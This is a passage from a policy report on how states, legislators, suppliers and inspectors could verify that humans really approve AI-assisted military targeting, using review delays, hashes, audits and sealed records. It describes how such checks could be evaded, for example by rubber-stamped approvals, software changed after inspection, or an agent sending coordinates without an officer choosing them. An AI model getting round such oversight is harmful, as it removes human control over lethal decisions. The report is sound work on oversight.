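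ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum delay of five seconds, which commanders could raise, mainly to prevent approvals too quick for a human to have considered. Systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, and operational commanders could waive the rule. An inspector would have to check the waivers too, since daily waivers would leave the rule with little effect. ARI concedes that the delay could be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons react at machine speed.

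A minimum review time also has to be paired with a rule requiring approval, because on its own it could allow software to wait five seconds and then fire even if no one had answered. A headquarters could record which images an officer opened, but that wouldn't prove the officer had examined them, since an officer under pressure could click through them all.

### Software that changes after an inspection

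Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or autonomously, depending on its program. Armed forces would consider it too intrusive to let foreigners read that program, and even if they agreed, they could upload another version soon after the inspectors left.

One defense against changes made after an inspection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, suggests storing the codes after an inspection. At the next visit, inspectors calculate them again to see whether the files have changed.

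A hash of the program would not be enough for a language-model agent, because staff can change its behavior without changing its program. For example, they might replace the instruction "show the ten highest targets" with "show the five highest". Hashes would also need to cover the model, its instructions, its permissions and the settings of the approval screen. The intelligence database changes all day, so instead of hashing it, headquarters would have to keep a copy of what the agent retrieved for each recommendation.

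An inspector also cannot tell from a changed code whether the change matters, since it could be a corrected spelling mistake or a new model. The Cove's article suggests that Australia specify when updating, retraining or replacing a model requires a new legal review. The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would require monitoring for changes in a system's data, surroundings or use that could make it fail. Neither specifies how large a change must be to count, so two inspectors could easily disagree.

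### Who could do the checking?

#### The armed force

An armed force has the logs, the specialists who understand them and the security clearances. According to Airwars, the geospatial agency already has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with a target's folder until the strike, investigators could tell whether AI had contributed, which Central Command could not do for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

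An armed force may lack the staff or the will to investigate itself. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in March 2026 that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection center by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Five months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings of its investigation, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Outsiders cannot assess those findings until they are released, though the delay does not show that the investigation was poor.

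#### Legislators

Congress mostly receives information about whole systems. The Coons–Reed bill would add a yearly report until 2037 on how the department runs its reviews. Any congressional defense committee could also block an exemption for a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if it objected within 30 days. Neither measure would show lawmakers how long officers took to approve targets on a particular night.

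To check whether approvals followed a rule, auditors with security clearance would need access to individual records, though they would not have to read them all. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approvals broke the rule. An auditor who checked 100 at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and checking 250 would raise the chance to about 94 percent. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a headquarters that chose it could leave out the worst cases. Auditors also need a count of weapons released to notice a strike that has no record.

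#### Suppliers

A supplier that knows its model well may still know almost nothing about how it is used. Anthropic said in an April 2026 court filing that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them on classified systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said of the war with Iran that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei could reasonably trust the Pentagon's assurance, but he had no way to check it.

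OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its limits, which include a ban on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, including programs that screen their use, and involves employees with security clearances.

This gives OpenAI more to inspect than Anthropic says it had. Still, OpenAI might see a request to rank forty targets and the model's answer without knowing whether the answer went to an officer or straight to the command software. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its contract does not allow. That makes sense for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but it does not rule out an agent in the cloud that picks a building and sends the coordinates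 to a missile.

Giving suppliers more access would also revive the Pentagon's fear that a company might interfere with a military operation. Letting suppliers read logs but not change or stop the model would reduce that risk, though the armed force would still have to trust their employees with information about its targets.

#### Other states

Foreign inspectors have the hardest task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares it with nuclear arms control, where inspectors once told apart two identical-looking missiles by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Experts from both sides could trust that measurement, but no comparable instrument can detect what an AI system will do.

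*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn 2025) suggests that after an attack, other states can examine captured drones and look for reactions too fast for a person or swarms too large for human operators to control. A drone that cannot receive commands probably acted autonomously. But these clues help little with planning software. A captured drone may show that it received coordinates by radio, but not whether an officer or an agent chose them. An eleven-minute response to a launcher would not indicate autonomy either, because a person could easily respond that quickly.

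Altmann's proposal would give foreign inspectors better evidence. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud first outlined it in 2013, and ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, from a group of researchers who favor a ban, presents it as an answer to claims that nobody could verify one. It would work in four steps:

1. For every attack by a remotely operated weapon, the armed force records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records the release.
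2. Computers immediately calculate a hash of each record. The control station also sends its code to the weapon, which stores it as evidence that a radio link existed.
3. An international body collects the codes. The records themselves stay with the armed force, so the codes reveal nothing useful to an enemy.
4. Months later, the body asks for selected records, recalculates their codes and compares them with the ones it collected.

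If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since the attack. The method cannot prove that the original recording was genuine, and Altmann says researchers still need to study ways of cheating. It also covers only the operator of a weapon, not the headquarters behind it. Extending it to planning software would mean sealing the agent's proposal, the full list of candidates and what the commander saw on screen. States would probably resist handing over such records even a year later, because the records would reveal how they find targets.

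Monitoring the computers is another possibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify such agreements, from security features in chips to interviews and protection for whistleblowers. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and a headquarters may need far fewer. Much of the technology does not exist yet, but a whistleblower could report that an approval screen was a sham without needing any new equipment.

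*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting devices that check or enforce rules inside military systems. If the devices only checked compliance, a state could switch them off at any moment. The paper also leaves open how rivals could confirm that a state had installed the devices properly without learning too much about the rest of the system.

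States sometimes accept rules that nobody can verify. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Difficulty of inspection therefore does not rule out a treaty on military AI, although governments would have to rely more on trust. Altmann thinks sealed records could help even before a treaty exists, if states let a trusted intermediary hold the codes and confirm that recordings are authentic.
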